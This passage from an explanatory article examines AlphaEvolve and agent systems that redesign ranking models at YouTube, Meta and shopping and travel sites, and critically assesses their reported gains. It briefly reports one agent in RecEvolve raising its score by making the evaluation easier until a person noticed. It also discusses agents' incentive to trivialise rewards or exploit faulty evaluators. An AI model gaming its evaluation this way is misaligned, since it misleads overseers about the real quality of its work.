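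Google both built the heuristic and measured its effect. Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error, and they don't explain how they estimated what the old heuristic would have stranded under the same load. The simulator and the live measurements agree, so a real gain is likely, but outsiders can't tell how precise the 0.7% is.

### What a readable formula reveals

Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to score the machines. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no figures for the difference in performance, but the other advantages are plausible. If Borg assigns a job to an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the score by hand and see which term determined the choice. A network's output depends on thousands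 or millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

Reading the code can also expose mistakes. The published version calls $c$ the `cpu_residual`, but a residual is normally what remains, and $c$ is the share the job would take. Someone who trusted the name would conclude that the heuristic favours tight fits, when $c + m$ favours machines with plenty of room. The formula would also divide by zero for a job requesting no cores, unless other code prevents this.

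It is harder to see from the formula how well the heuristic will work under a given load. For example, the same two empty machines might receive two jobs that need 2 cores and 8 GB each, then a third that needs 9 cores and 36 GB. All three jobs need cores and memory in the same proportion as the machines have them, so only $c + m$ matters. The first job goes to A. The second scores $-2.5$ on A and $-2.4$ on B, so it goes to B. The third then fits on neither machine, even though 16 cores and 64 GB are free in total. A rule that filled one machine before starting the next would have placed all three.

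Borg's other objectives may prevent this outcome in practice. Otherwise, the damage depends on how often very large jobs follow small ones. That frequency can't be determined from the formula, but Google's simulator can estimate it for past workloads. If customers or Google's own researchers suddenly submitted many more large jobs, the heuristic could become a poor choice even if nobody changed the code.

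Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined two programs evolved by FunSearch to test the claim that such code is readable. The programs' task resembles Borg's but involves only one resource. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must pack them into as few bins as possible.

The first program is a chain of 11 conditions that score each bin by the space the item would leave in it. More than half of these conditions never affect the result, because they score bins that would have 7 to 21 units left below an empty bin, and an empty bin is always available. Herrmann and Pallez could work this out from the code.

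The second program is shorter but harder to understand. Its last step takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in scheduling, could not tell from the code what this achieved, so they ran the program on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of a simple rule that picks the emptiest bin in use. They found that the program usually opens a new bin when the simple rule would leave less than about 20 units free. This threshold appears nowhere in the code, and Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they had to study the program as a black box.

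In experiments with fewer than 90 items, the first program did worse on average than BestFit, the standard rule of choosing the fullest bin that still has room. Both programs also did poorly on items drawn from other size distributions. Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, which slightly outperformed the evolved programs even on the data used to evolve them. They admit that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them.

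The Borg heuristic is much easier to follow than FunSearch's second program because a machine's score doesn't depend on its neighbours. But to find out how the heuristic would handle an unusual load, an auditor would still need a simulator and realistic workloads, and only Google has both for Borg.

### Kernels, storage and caches

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve code without changing its results, much as ECO does with Google's existing programs. For a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that divides large matrices into smaller tiles. The search used half of a collection of real input sizes and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel, which performs a central step in many language models, 32% faster. Tests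 on random inputs checked each edit, and human experts confirmed the final version was correct for all inputs. In a chip circuit, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits that later design tools also found independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports newer results, including one for Spanner, a database that Google runs internally and offers to customers. Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree. It first appends new data quickly, then repeatedly merges it into larger sorted files, a process called compaction. As a result, it may write the same record to storage many times. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. If a request to save 1 GB eventually causes 10 GB of writes, the write amplification is 10.

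AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that control compaction in Spanner, and write amplification fell by 20%, equivalent to a drop from 10 to 8. *Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space* (Sarkar, Staratzis and colleagues) explains that compaction also affects read speed, storage space and the handling of deletions. Less frequent compaction saves writes, but reads may have to search more files and deleted records can stay in storage longer. Google DeepMind gives no figures for read speed, storage space or deletions. Google's engineers would probably have noticed much slower reads, but the 20% reduction alone doesn't show whether Spanner improved overall.

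Google DeepMind also reports a reduction of nearly 9% in the storage footprint of software, meaning the space that programs take up, not users' data. AlphaEvolve contributed indirectly, since it "provided insights" for new compiler strategies. Later accounts omitted these details. Google's release announcement in July credited AlphaEvolve with the reduction itself, and the trade publication InfoQ shortened the claim to a 9% cut in "storage footprint".

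Google DeepMind does not name the work behind the 9%, but *Magellan* (2026) describes a similar project. It uses AlphaEvolve to write inlining rules that make compiled programs smaller. MLGO had trained a neural network to make the same inlining decisions.

The third result concerns cache replacement policies. A cache keeps recently or frequently used data in fast memory, and the policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient policies in two days, a task that previously took months of intensive work. These figures are development times. Google DeepMind doesn't report the share of requests the cache can answer, which is the usual measure of its performance.

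Estimates of saved labour are also easy to get wrong. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering effort on the matrix-multiplication kernel, while the estimate in the May 2025 announcement was weeks. Google made all the May 2026 measurements itself and did not publish its methods or an outside check.

### Customers who write their own evaluators

Google Cloud opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). It made the service generally available on 9 July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. A customer supplies a seed program and an evaluator. Google's service generates candidate programs, and the customer's own computers fetch them, run them and send back the scores. An experiment can produce up to 100,000 programs over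 seven days, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

Customers, not Google, run the evaluator, and Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* makes them responsible for its networking, security and access controls. Because the evaluator executes code written by a language model, customers have to protect their systems from that code. In its documentation, Google advises them to stop any candidate program after 30 minutes at most and to reject code that contains certain risky commands.

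Customers also have to decide what counts as correct, and Google's advice on this is inconsistent. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends giving any wrong program a failing score, as KernelEvolve does. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests, because it makes nearly correct programs easier to identify during the search.

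Partial credit can let an incorrect program outscore a correct one. In the earlier video example, program C took 0.7 ms and answered 463 of 500 requests correctly, while B took 1.5 ms and was always right. If the evaluator subtracts the running time in milliseconds from the share of correct answers, C scores 0.23 and B scores $-0.5$. Customers can give partial credit during the search and still accept only programs that pass every test, but they have to enforce that rule separately. Google also publishes advice on preventing candidates from exploiting faulty evaluators, but leaves customers to apply it.

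The choice of seed program can also make results misleading. The *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises against starting from highly optimised code, because the search would have little room to improve it. A weaker seed also makes the percentage gain look larger, so customers need to compare the winning program with the code they already use.

Writing a good evaluator takes time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the rewards that lead to valid solutions. Google had a simulator and years of records for Borg, but few customers will have the same for their own systems.

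Customers also decide whether to deploy the result. JetBrains' *How we use AlphaEvolve to make complex IDE algorithms faster* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up the B-tree, the data structure behind the company's code index. Only two of five generated candidates showed a statistically significant improvement in integration tests, which run the component as part of the larger product. Without these tests, JetBrains could have adopted code that made no measurable difference.

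The success stories in the release announcement are customer testimonials. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that they come with no independent benchmarks.

Customers can also delegate much of the remaining work to a coding assistant. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, the assistant can guide them through configuration, run the evaluation loop and help add the best program to their codebase. If the assistant also writes the evaluator, the engineer who approves the change may have written neither the new algorithm nor the test it passed.

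## Agents that redesign ranking models

Google could test Borg's new heuristic on old workloads, but logs of past use are much less useful for predicting how people will react to a new ranking model. Teams at Google, Meta and some travel and shopping companies nonetheless use language-model agents to redesign ranking models. The agents train many candidates and compare them on proxy metrics, and live tests then show whether users benefit.

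### A search around a training run

Wang and colleagues describe the task of YouTube's agents as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\Phi$ be its configuration, which engineers normally settle before training starts. The configuration includes the structure of the network, the rule that updates the weights and the definition of the reward. Training on the logged data $\mathcal{D}$ looks for the weights with the lowest loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the training labels:

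$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi).$$

The outer problem is to choose the configuration:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C.$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the trained model's north-star metric in live use, $\mathcal{G}$ measures resource use, such as training computation, and $C$ is the limit on that use.

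Training uses gradients, which show whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The outer search has no gradients, because nobody can calculate how changing a line of code would affect users' satisfaction, so it has to try configurations one by one. Each trial takes hours of training followed by days or weeks of live traffic. The loss is available much sooner, but a configuration with a lower loss doesn't necessarily have a higher $\mathcal{M}$. YouTube's system therefore screens candidates with proxy metrics and uses live traffic to test only the few that look best.

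### YouTube's two agents and their journal

The offline agent generates the candidates. It runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished ones. Its language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in one of three roles, specialising in the update rule, the architecture or the reward. Wang and colleagues split the work because a single role with access to the whole codebase began to hallucinate at about 400,000 tokens of context.

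Each proposal edits roughly ten lines of a model definition about a thousand lines long. When the agent had to write out the complete configuration, it often dropped settings it should have kept or introduced syntax errors. Short edits also leave room for about a hundred past trials in every prompt.

The online agent runs once a day and ranks all the candidates so far. When a candidate enters the top group, the agent trains it fully and gives it live traffic. The agent continues the live tests of candidates that stay in the top group and ends the tests of those that drop out, which frees their computing resources.

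Both agents read from and write to the experiment journal, a shared record of every configuration with its offline score and any live results. For example, wider networks might keep lowering the loss, which the offline agent is scored on, without ever improving the live metrics. The agent can see this in the journal and propose something else. Engineers provide the initial research idea and review the live results at the end.

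Without explicit instructions, the offline agent made only small changes, such as proposing a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. Wang and colleagues now ask for set numbers of proposals that explore, refine earlier successes or try something new. When the journal was nearly empty, the agent proposed textbook ideas, so each day's search now starts with the best findings from the day before.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the system matter, using six runs of 70 ideas each to improve the update rule. On a normalised loss, where lower is better, the full system scored $-0.84$. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 0.85, and removing the history of past trials gave 1.05. Both differences are large compared with the uncertainty. The evidence is weak for their claim that telling the model it is an expert engineer is critical. Without that instruction,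 the score was $-0.52$. Its interval, from $-1.43$ to 0.38, overlaps most of the full system's interval, from $-1.70$ to $-0.01$.

The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Training the candidates cost extra, and that cost grows with the number of models tested.

### Update rules, gates and faster training

The agents worked on the model that orders videos on YouTube's watch page and later on another part of the site. Wang and colleagues report two unnamed live metrics, one for all of YouTube and one for the part of the site where the model runs. The table gives results, with 95% confidence intervals, for the agents' changes to update rules and architectures. The agents also edited the reward.

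| Change | Where | All of YouTube | That part of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adagrad to RMSprop | Watch page | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training 4 times as fast | Watch page | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training another 2 times as fast | Watch page | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated path | Watch page | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
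| Refined gate | Watch page | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New update rule (FTRL) | Second area | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Wide & Deep architecture | Second area | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Four of the fourteen results are not statistically significant because their intervals include zero. These are the two results for the fourfold speed-up, and the YouTube-wide results for the twofold speed-up and the refined gate.

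Adagrad and RMSprop are update rules, which engineers usually call optimisers, although they have nothing to do with program optimisers. Both divide each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the step is $\eta\, g_t / \sqrt{v_t}$, and the rules differ in how they calculate $v_t$:

$$\text{Adagrad: } v_t = v_{t-1} + g_t^2, \qquad \text{RMSprop: } v_t = \rho\, v_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\, g_t^2.$$

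Adagrad's sum of squared gradients can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking. With the old learning rate of 0.1 and gradients that always equal 1, the step is 0.001 after 10,000 updates and 0.0001 after a million. RMSprop gives old gradients less and less weight. With the agent's settings, $\eta = 0.005$ and $\rho = 0.95$, and the same gradients, the step would settle at 0.005. This probably helps a model that has to keep learning as videos and tastes change, although Wang and colleagues don't explain the gain.

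The gated path replaced a small block inside the network. In simplified code, the old block was:

```
h   = relu(dense(inputs, 128))
out = layer_norm(relu(dense(h, 128)))
```

The agent's version was:

```
h     = relu(dense(inputs, 128))
value = dense(h, 32)
gate  = sigmoid(dense(h, 32))
out   = value * gate
```

Each dense layer here computes 128 or 32 weighted sums of its inputs. `relu` turns negative numbers into zero, and `layer_norm` rescales the results to a standard range. In the new block, `sigmoid` turns each gate into a number between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies every value by its gate. A value of 2 becomes 1.8 with a gate of 0.9, but only 0.1 with a gate of 0.05. The network can therefore suppress a signal for some users and use it for others.

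The idea resembles gated linear units, which researchers already used in language models. The agent also cut the block's output from 128 numbers to 32 and removed the rescaling, so the live test measured all three changes together. The second step of the block now has 8,192 weights instead of 16,384, not counting constants, and some of the gain may come from the smaller size. In a later round, the agent replaced the sigmoid with GELU, a smooth relative of `relu`, and added rescaling again. These changes improved the watch page's metric but not the YouTube-wide one, so people may have watched more on that page and less elsewhere.

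The agent made training eight times faster in two stages by adjusting batch sizes, the number of passes through the data and the settings of the update rule. A non-significant result is acceptable here because the aim was to save time without hurting the service. But the interval for the first stage includes a YouTube-wide loss of 0.05%, almost as large as the gain from RMSprop. A stricter test would require the interval to exclude any loss larger than a limit chosen in advance. Faster training also lets the offline agent test more candidates with the same hardware.

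The largest gain in the table came from Wide & Deep, a design that Google researchers published in 2016. The older model in that part of the site may have had more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues do not say how many live tests failed, and selecting the winners of many noisy tests tends to exaggerate their gains.

### RecEvolve and NDCG

Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026), in *RecEvolve*, applied a similar system to a large two-tower retrieval model in production at Google. It judges candidates mainly by normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, the most common measure of how well a list is ordered. If $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$, then

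$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the best possible order}}.$$

Suppose a user likes two of the four videos in a list, so those two have relevance 1 and the others have 0. The four positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. If the model puts the liked videos second and fourth, the list's DCG is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. The best order puts them first and second, for a DCG of 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.06/1.63 = 0.65. Moving the lower liked video from fourth to third would raise the NDCG only to 0.69, while moving the upper one from second to first would raise it to 0.88.

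In RecEvolve, an orchestrating agent keeps the full record of the session and gives tasks to three other agents. One proposes an idea, another criticises it before it uses any computing time, and the third writes the code in a separate branch. These three agents have no memory of their own, so the orchestrator sends the relevant history with each task. If a trained candidate beats the best NDCG so far by a set margin and keeps the secondary metrics above their thresholds, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the system restores the previous code.

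RecEvolve ran five experiments at a time and completed 41 in about two days, each taking more than three hours. The main accepted changes came in this order:

| Run | Change | NDCG@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Existing model | 0.4796 |
| 2 | Learn the temperature during training | 0.4996 |
| 6 | Predict the temperature from the user's features | Not given |
| 18 | Weight training examples by watch time | 0.5529 |
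| 20 | Add layers that multiply user features together | Not given |
| 23 | Use the square root of watch time as the weight | Not given |
| 26 | Combine the changes of runs 20 and 23 | Not given |
| 36 | Add gates to the dense layers | Not given |
| 40 | Lower the learning rate along a cosine curve | 0.5751 |

The temperature and the watch-time weight both belong to the loss. For each user, training raises the match score $s_+$ of a video the user watched above the scores $s_j$ of the videos in the same batch. A standard form of this loss, with a weight added, is

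$$-w \log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in score affect the fraction. If the watched video scores 0.8 and a single rival scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.55 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.88 at $\tau = 0.1$. The weight $w$ makes some examples count more than others. If $w$ is the square root of watch time, a 100-minute view counts ten times as much as a one-minute view.

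More than half of the total gain in NDCG came between runs 2 and 18. Pan and colleagues attribute this to watch-time weighting, although the temperature change in run 6 may have contributed. Watch-time weighting changes the training objective rather than the network, so that the model learns to favour videos people watch for longer. Pan and colleagues do not say which videos count as relevant when they calculate NDCG. If longer views also count as more relevant in the test, part of the improvement comes from training the model on what the test measures.

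If every test case had only one relevant video, an NDCG of 0.5 would correspond to third place and 0.63 to second. The rise from 0.4796 to 0.5751 would then be a gain of roughly one place near the top of the list, which is substantial for a mature model.

In a live A/B test of the final model, user satisfaction rose by 3.77% and a measure called "unique content" rose by 7.44%. New items reached users faster, with a 16.5% improvement in the cold-start measure. Pan and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't define satisfaction or state how long the test lasted. For comparison, YouTube's learned ranking formula raised its own satisfaction measure by 0.21%. A gain of 3.77% would be unlikely to occur by chance in a test with many users, but without a definition of satisfaction it isn't clear how much better the service became.

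After run 40, RecEvolve produced only small adjustments that made the model worse, and it restored the earlier code each time. In long sessions it sometimes retried ideas that had already failed. In a separate session it raised its score by making the evaluation easier, until a person noticed.

### Meta's agents for advertising models

Meta has dozens of advertising models, and its engineers can't try every promising technique on all of them, so it built the Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) to run the experiments. REA takes ideas from a database of past experiments and from an agent that reads research papers. It first tests each idea separately, then combines the promising ones and spends the remaining computing budget on the best combinations. Engineers approve the budget beforehand. Training can take days, so REA shuts down after starting a job and resumes when the results arrive.

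Meta reports that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline across six models", but doesn't say how it measured accuracy or what the baseline was. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, it can't double for a model already right more than half the time. When people click on 1% of advertisements, even a model that always predicts "no click" is right 99% of the time. Meta also refers to "baseline approaches", so it may mean that REA's improvements were twice as large as those from earlier methods. Reducing error by 0.2% instead of 0.1% would then count as doubling.

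Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe a closely related system with more detail. Many of them also appear in Meta's credits for REA. A-MLE works in five parts:

1. It generates hypotheses from the model's current state, past trials and recent literature.
2. It plans which ones to test within the computing budget.
3. It edits the code in a sandbox, runs short checks and starts the full training jobs.
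4. It compares the results with the latest version of the production model and repeats runs whose scores vary too much.
5. It stores the outcome in a shared library, so that a technique that worked on one model can be tried on similar ones.

The published gains come from one small experimental model that predicts a quantity rather than a click:

| A-MLE's search | Reduction in offline error | Change in training speed |
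|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis, a larger architecture | 0.44% | None |
| Several rounds of architecture changes | 0.58% | None |
| Architecture and efficiency ideas combined | 2.56% | +0.42% |

The best search reduced error by about 2.6%. That may be valuable in advertising, but it is far from doubling accuracy. Gao and colleagues report no live test of these changes, so the effect on users and advertisers is unknown. They write that A-MLE improved a majority of the models it worked on and completed several times as many experiments per engineer, but they give no figures for either claim.

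The best results came from transferring a technique from one model to a similar one that had not yet used it. A-MLE did worse when a model had recently changed, because its ideas were suited to the older version. It also called functions that didn't exist, treated computer failures as evidence that an idea was bad, and promoted candidates after a single lucky run. Automatic checks and repeated runs have reduced these errors.

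Gao and colleagues conclude that the tools around a language model matter more than its ability to reason. In one benchmark, an agent with tools and knowledge specific to Meta's models answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 16% for a general machine-learning agent and 8% for a plain language model. But when they kept the tools fixed and changed the language model, weaker models could not run the workflow at all, and some invented job identifiers. The large drop at YouTube from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash also suggests that good tools cannot make up for a weak model.

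### Search suggestions, hotels and shopping

Published work on agents that redesign ranking models in live services covers search suggestions, hotel search and shopping. There is no known published case of an agent redesigning how a live web search engine or app store ranks results, though companies may be doing this without publishing it.

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes the largest published search of this kind, also at Meta. The model being redesigned ranks the suggestions shown when a user taps the search bar but has not yet typed anything. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 writes seven changes to the model. Meta trains all seven in parallel, along with a "variance probe" that measures how much scores differ by chance alone.

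The agents try to reduce normalised entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. It divides the model's error by the error of always predicting the average rate, so a model no better than that baseline scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0. The objective gives a weight of 0.3 to predicting clicks and 0.7 to predicting what users do afterwards. An earlier version scored only click predictions, which rewarded the agents for predicting obvious cases where users were heading for a known destination.

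Over 31 days and about 360,000 hours of GPU time, the agents tested 1,097 candidates and accepted 325, each of which had to beat its variance probe by at least 0.0005. The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388. If all 325 had entered the model and kept their gains, it would have fallen by at least 0.16, about seven times the actual drop. Many accepted changes were alternatives from the same round that the agents never combined, and some probably scored well by chance. Li and colleagues describe the acceptances as search decisions, so the 29.6% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the agents found real improvements.

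Reducing and then removing "label smoothing" made the two largest contributions to the offline gain. Label smoothing trains the model to predict slightly more than zero for actions that users did not take. With smoothing at 0.02, a model learns to predict about $0.02 + 0.98p$ when the true probability is $p$. Removing smoothing makes the predictions more accurate but does not change their order, because the formula increases with $p$. Part of the offline gain may therefore have had little effect on which suggestions users saw.

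In a week-long live test, the number of searches rose by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. The increase is statistically significant, but more searches are not always better, since people also search again when they don't find what they want. Li and colleagues describe the effect on later engagement only as "directionally positive". The agents' objective did not include speed, and the new model made the page slower to appear, which worsened a guardrail metric.

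*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes the use of agents to improve Trip.com's model for ranking hotels and other accommodation. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a booking, above a randomly chosen negative one. A redesign by people had raised the average AUC by 0.00118, and the agents added 0.00083.

The agents' first two designs scored worse than the human design. The agents then found that the learning rate was too high for the new architecture, and the score recovered once they cut the rate to a fifth of its value partway through training. Every result comes from a single training run, so Wu and Hsieh can't say how much of the gain is due to chance. Trip.com later tested the new model live only together with other changes, so there is no live result for the agents' part alone.

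The largest reported gains are in online shopping. *PEAR* (2026) describes a system that uses evidence from both offline and live tests. In two A/B tests, its optimised search strategies raised orders per daily user by 2.73% and 3.30%. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) describes agents that continuously update the model used to assess whether products match a query.

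*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, a system that Shopee uses for shopping recommendations. Sortify tunes seven numbers in the ranking formula without changing the model itself. Every four hours, a conventional search algorithm tries 5,000 settings, while a language model corrects the estimates of how offline gains carry over to live sales. In one country, sales value per user rose by 4.15% in a seven-day test, and Shopee rolled the new settings out to everyone. In another, the predicted offline gain grew from 18.2% to 41.6% over seven rounds, but the live change in sales ranged only from −3.6% to +9.2%.

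### Evolving retrieval functions

Researchers outside the large search companies have used public collections of queries and documents instead. Nian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RankEvolve*, applied a version of AlphaEvolve's method to BM25, a formula from the 1990s that many search engines still use to find documents containing the words of a query:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}.$$

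$f$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is large for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With the usual setting of $k_1 = 0.9$ and a document of average length, the fraction equals 1 for one occurrence and only 1.74 for ten.

GPT-5.2 rewrote the program over 300 steps. The evaluator used twelve collections and gave 80% of the weight to recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, and 20% to NDCG@10. The final program also compares word beginnings, pairs of words and short strings of letters. It gives very common words almost no weight, without any explicit instruction to ignore them. Search specialists have long known most of these ideas, which were probably in GPT-5.2's training data.

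On sixteen collections that the search had not used, the combined score rose from 49.77 to 52.22, which is good evidence that the new program does more than fit the test data. NDCG fell slightly on one group of collections, from 48.16 to 47.90, which is unsurprising because it had little weight in the score. The score did not include speed, and the new program took 649 milliseconds per query, compared with 57 for the original. An earlier version from step 177 had reached 51.20 in 172 milliseconds, so the later steps added about one point but made each query take nearly four times as long. These are research programs in Python, and a company could make them faster, but a search engine would need a version that used much less computation to run it on every query.

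A search practitioner tried a similar experiment with a coding agent in *autoresearching a better msmarco bm25* (2026). He declined to claim that he had found a better BM25 and warned that information from the validation data can leak into the agent's search.

*EvoRank* shows that an apparent improvement can disappear on new queries. It used public data from Expedia's hotel search, with relevance 5 for a booking and 1 for a click. In one experiment, the language model could edit only the training objective. Scores rose steadily on the small sample used to select candidates, but on 60,000 new queries the best objective beat the original by only 0.0002 in NDCG@10. Random changes did at least as well as the language model's. A typical component of the objective contributed less than 0.005, while the sample's margin of error was 0.007 to 0.009, so the search mostly selected candidates that scored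 well by chance.

The gains were large enough to measure when the language model could also edit the features and the combination of models. About 70% of the gains carried over to new queries, and the best program scored 0.4352, compared with 0.4296 for a carefully tuned standard model. Each run cost about ten dollars.

The comparison between evolved programs and the standard model depended on how well the standard model was tuned. After training on the full dataset, one evolved program scored 0.4490 and beat a standard model whose settings came from a small sample. Retuning the standard model on the full dataset raised its score to 0.4544, ahead of the evolved program. The evolved program regained the lead, at 0.4619, only after it received the same tuned settings.

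## Letting the optimiser change what a ranking system aims at

When RecEvolve weighted training examples by watch time, it changed what the retrieval model learned to favour. At YouTube, an agent goes further and writes new code for the reward. The reported gains are small but statistically significant, though it is less clear whether viewers benefit.

### Three aims in one video session

A ranking model learns to maximise one measure, the company judges its service by another, and users may want something else. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) says that Netflix's recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs because they are proxies for long-term retention. Members can play a title and keep subscribing but still feel that watching it was a waste of time.

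In an invented example, a woman opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap. She watches the first half of a tutorial, and the service must choose the next video. Its ranking model was trained to maximise viewing time, but the company's main measure of success is the share of users who return the next day.

| Next video | Expected viewing | Chance that she returns on Monday | Her own view on Monday |
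|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours quarrelling, a compilation | 25 minutes | 60% | Wishes she had gone to bed |
| First episode of a serial | 12 minutes | 75% | Enjoyed it, but would rather not have started |
| Second half of the tutorial | 6 minutes | 55% | Glad she watched it |

A video service could recommend videos of quarrels, a serial or a tutorial to a viewer. The training objective ranks the quarrels highest, the company's north-star metric ranks the serial highest, and the viewer would have chosen the tutorial. If an engineer noticed that the quarrels were reducing return visits, he could rewrite the reward so that the model picked the serial. The training objective would then match the company's metric, but the viewer still wouldn't get the tutorial.

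To do better, the company would need a measure closer to her view on Monday. It could survey her, but she would be answering between two videos, without much reflection. An optimiser can only use recorded data, and what users would endorse on reflection is the hardest of the three aims to observe.

### How YouTube's agent writes a reward

When YouTube's offline agent works on the reward, it can choose among about a hundred signals, including watch time, survey responses and retention. It first queries user logs for relationships between these signals. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that shared videos have higher watch times. Such a relationship is only a correlation. If people mostly share videos they have already watched to the end, a reward for sharing would partly count watch time twice.

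The query results go into the agent's next prompt, and the agent writes new reward code. YouTube then trains a model on each new reward and has to decide which model is best. For changes to the architecture it compares losses, but this doesn't work for changes to the reward. Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the actual reward $r$ and the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - \hat r)^2\right].$$

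If the agent halves every reward, the model learns to halve its predictions. The loss falls by 75%, but the model ranks the videos in the same order as before. If the agent gives every video a reward of 1, the model can predict the reward perfectly, so its loss is zero, but it learns nothing about which video to show. An agent that was scored on the loss and could edit the reward would therefore have a strong incentive to make the reward trivial.

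The agent therefore scores each model on a measure that doesn't depend on the reward. One such measure is the long-watch correlation, which is how well the model's predictions match whether users then watched a video past a certain length. Others are correlations with retention and with repeat viewing. The agent uses the same test for all candidates, so their scores are comparable. But the test has its own bias. In the Sunday session, the long-watch correlation would favour a model that puts the quarrels first, and only the live test that follows could correct this.

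The agent's main discovery was a signal for whether the user is "actively engaging" with content on the site. The old reward had the form $(A + B) \times C$, and the new one multiplies this by a factor $F$. Wang and colleagues publish the code with the signals removed, but the remaining code has roughly this structure:

$$F = \max\left(m,\; 1 - \frac{\max(0, x)}{c}\right).$$

The published version hides $m$, $x$ and $c$, and what $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for. It shows that a missing $x$ counts as zero, which makes $F$ equal to 1. If $c$ is positive, as seems likely, $F$ falls as $x$ grows until it reaches the floor $m$. With $c = 60$ and $m = 0.2$, for example, an $x$ of 30 would halve the reward.

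So the new signal probably discounts viewing when the user is inactive. If $x$ is minutes since the user last touched the screen, a video playing to a sleeping viewer counts for less, which seems sensible. If $x$ is the time since the user last liked or commented, the same formula favours videos that provoke reactions. These two rewards could affect users very differently, and outsiders can't tell from the published code which is closer to the one YouTube launched.

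In live tests, the new reward raised the watch page's metric by 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 0.22%, and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%). The agent also tuned four numbers in the existing reward, which raised the two metrics by 0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) and 0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%). Engineers had tried for several months and failed to find settings that improved both metrics, and the agent found some in two weeks. It had no offline score for this tuning, so all its evidence came from live users.

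On average, the changes made by YouTube's agents beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric. But Wang and colleagues name neither metric, so it is unclear what improved. They also describe the purpose of the new rewards sometimes as long-term satisfaction and sometimes as long-term engagement, which are different things in the Sunday session.

### Who decides what counts as better

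One can argue that a company with such an agent has handed over a value judgement:

1. The reward determines which video a user sees when the signals conflict, for instance when one video would hold her attention for longer and another would leave her more satisfied.
2. How much each of these should count is a value judgement. Logs record what people did, and no query can extract from them how much weight each outcome deserves.
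3. The agent writes the reward and may combine signals in ways no engineer had proposed.
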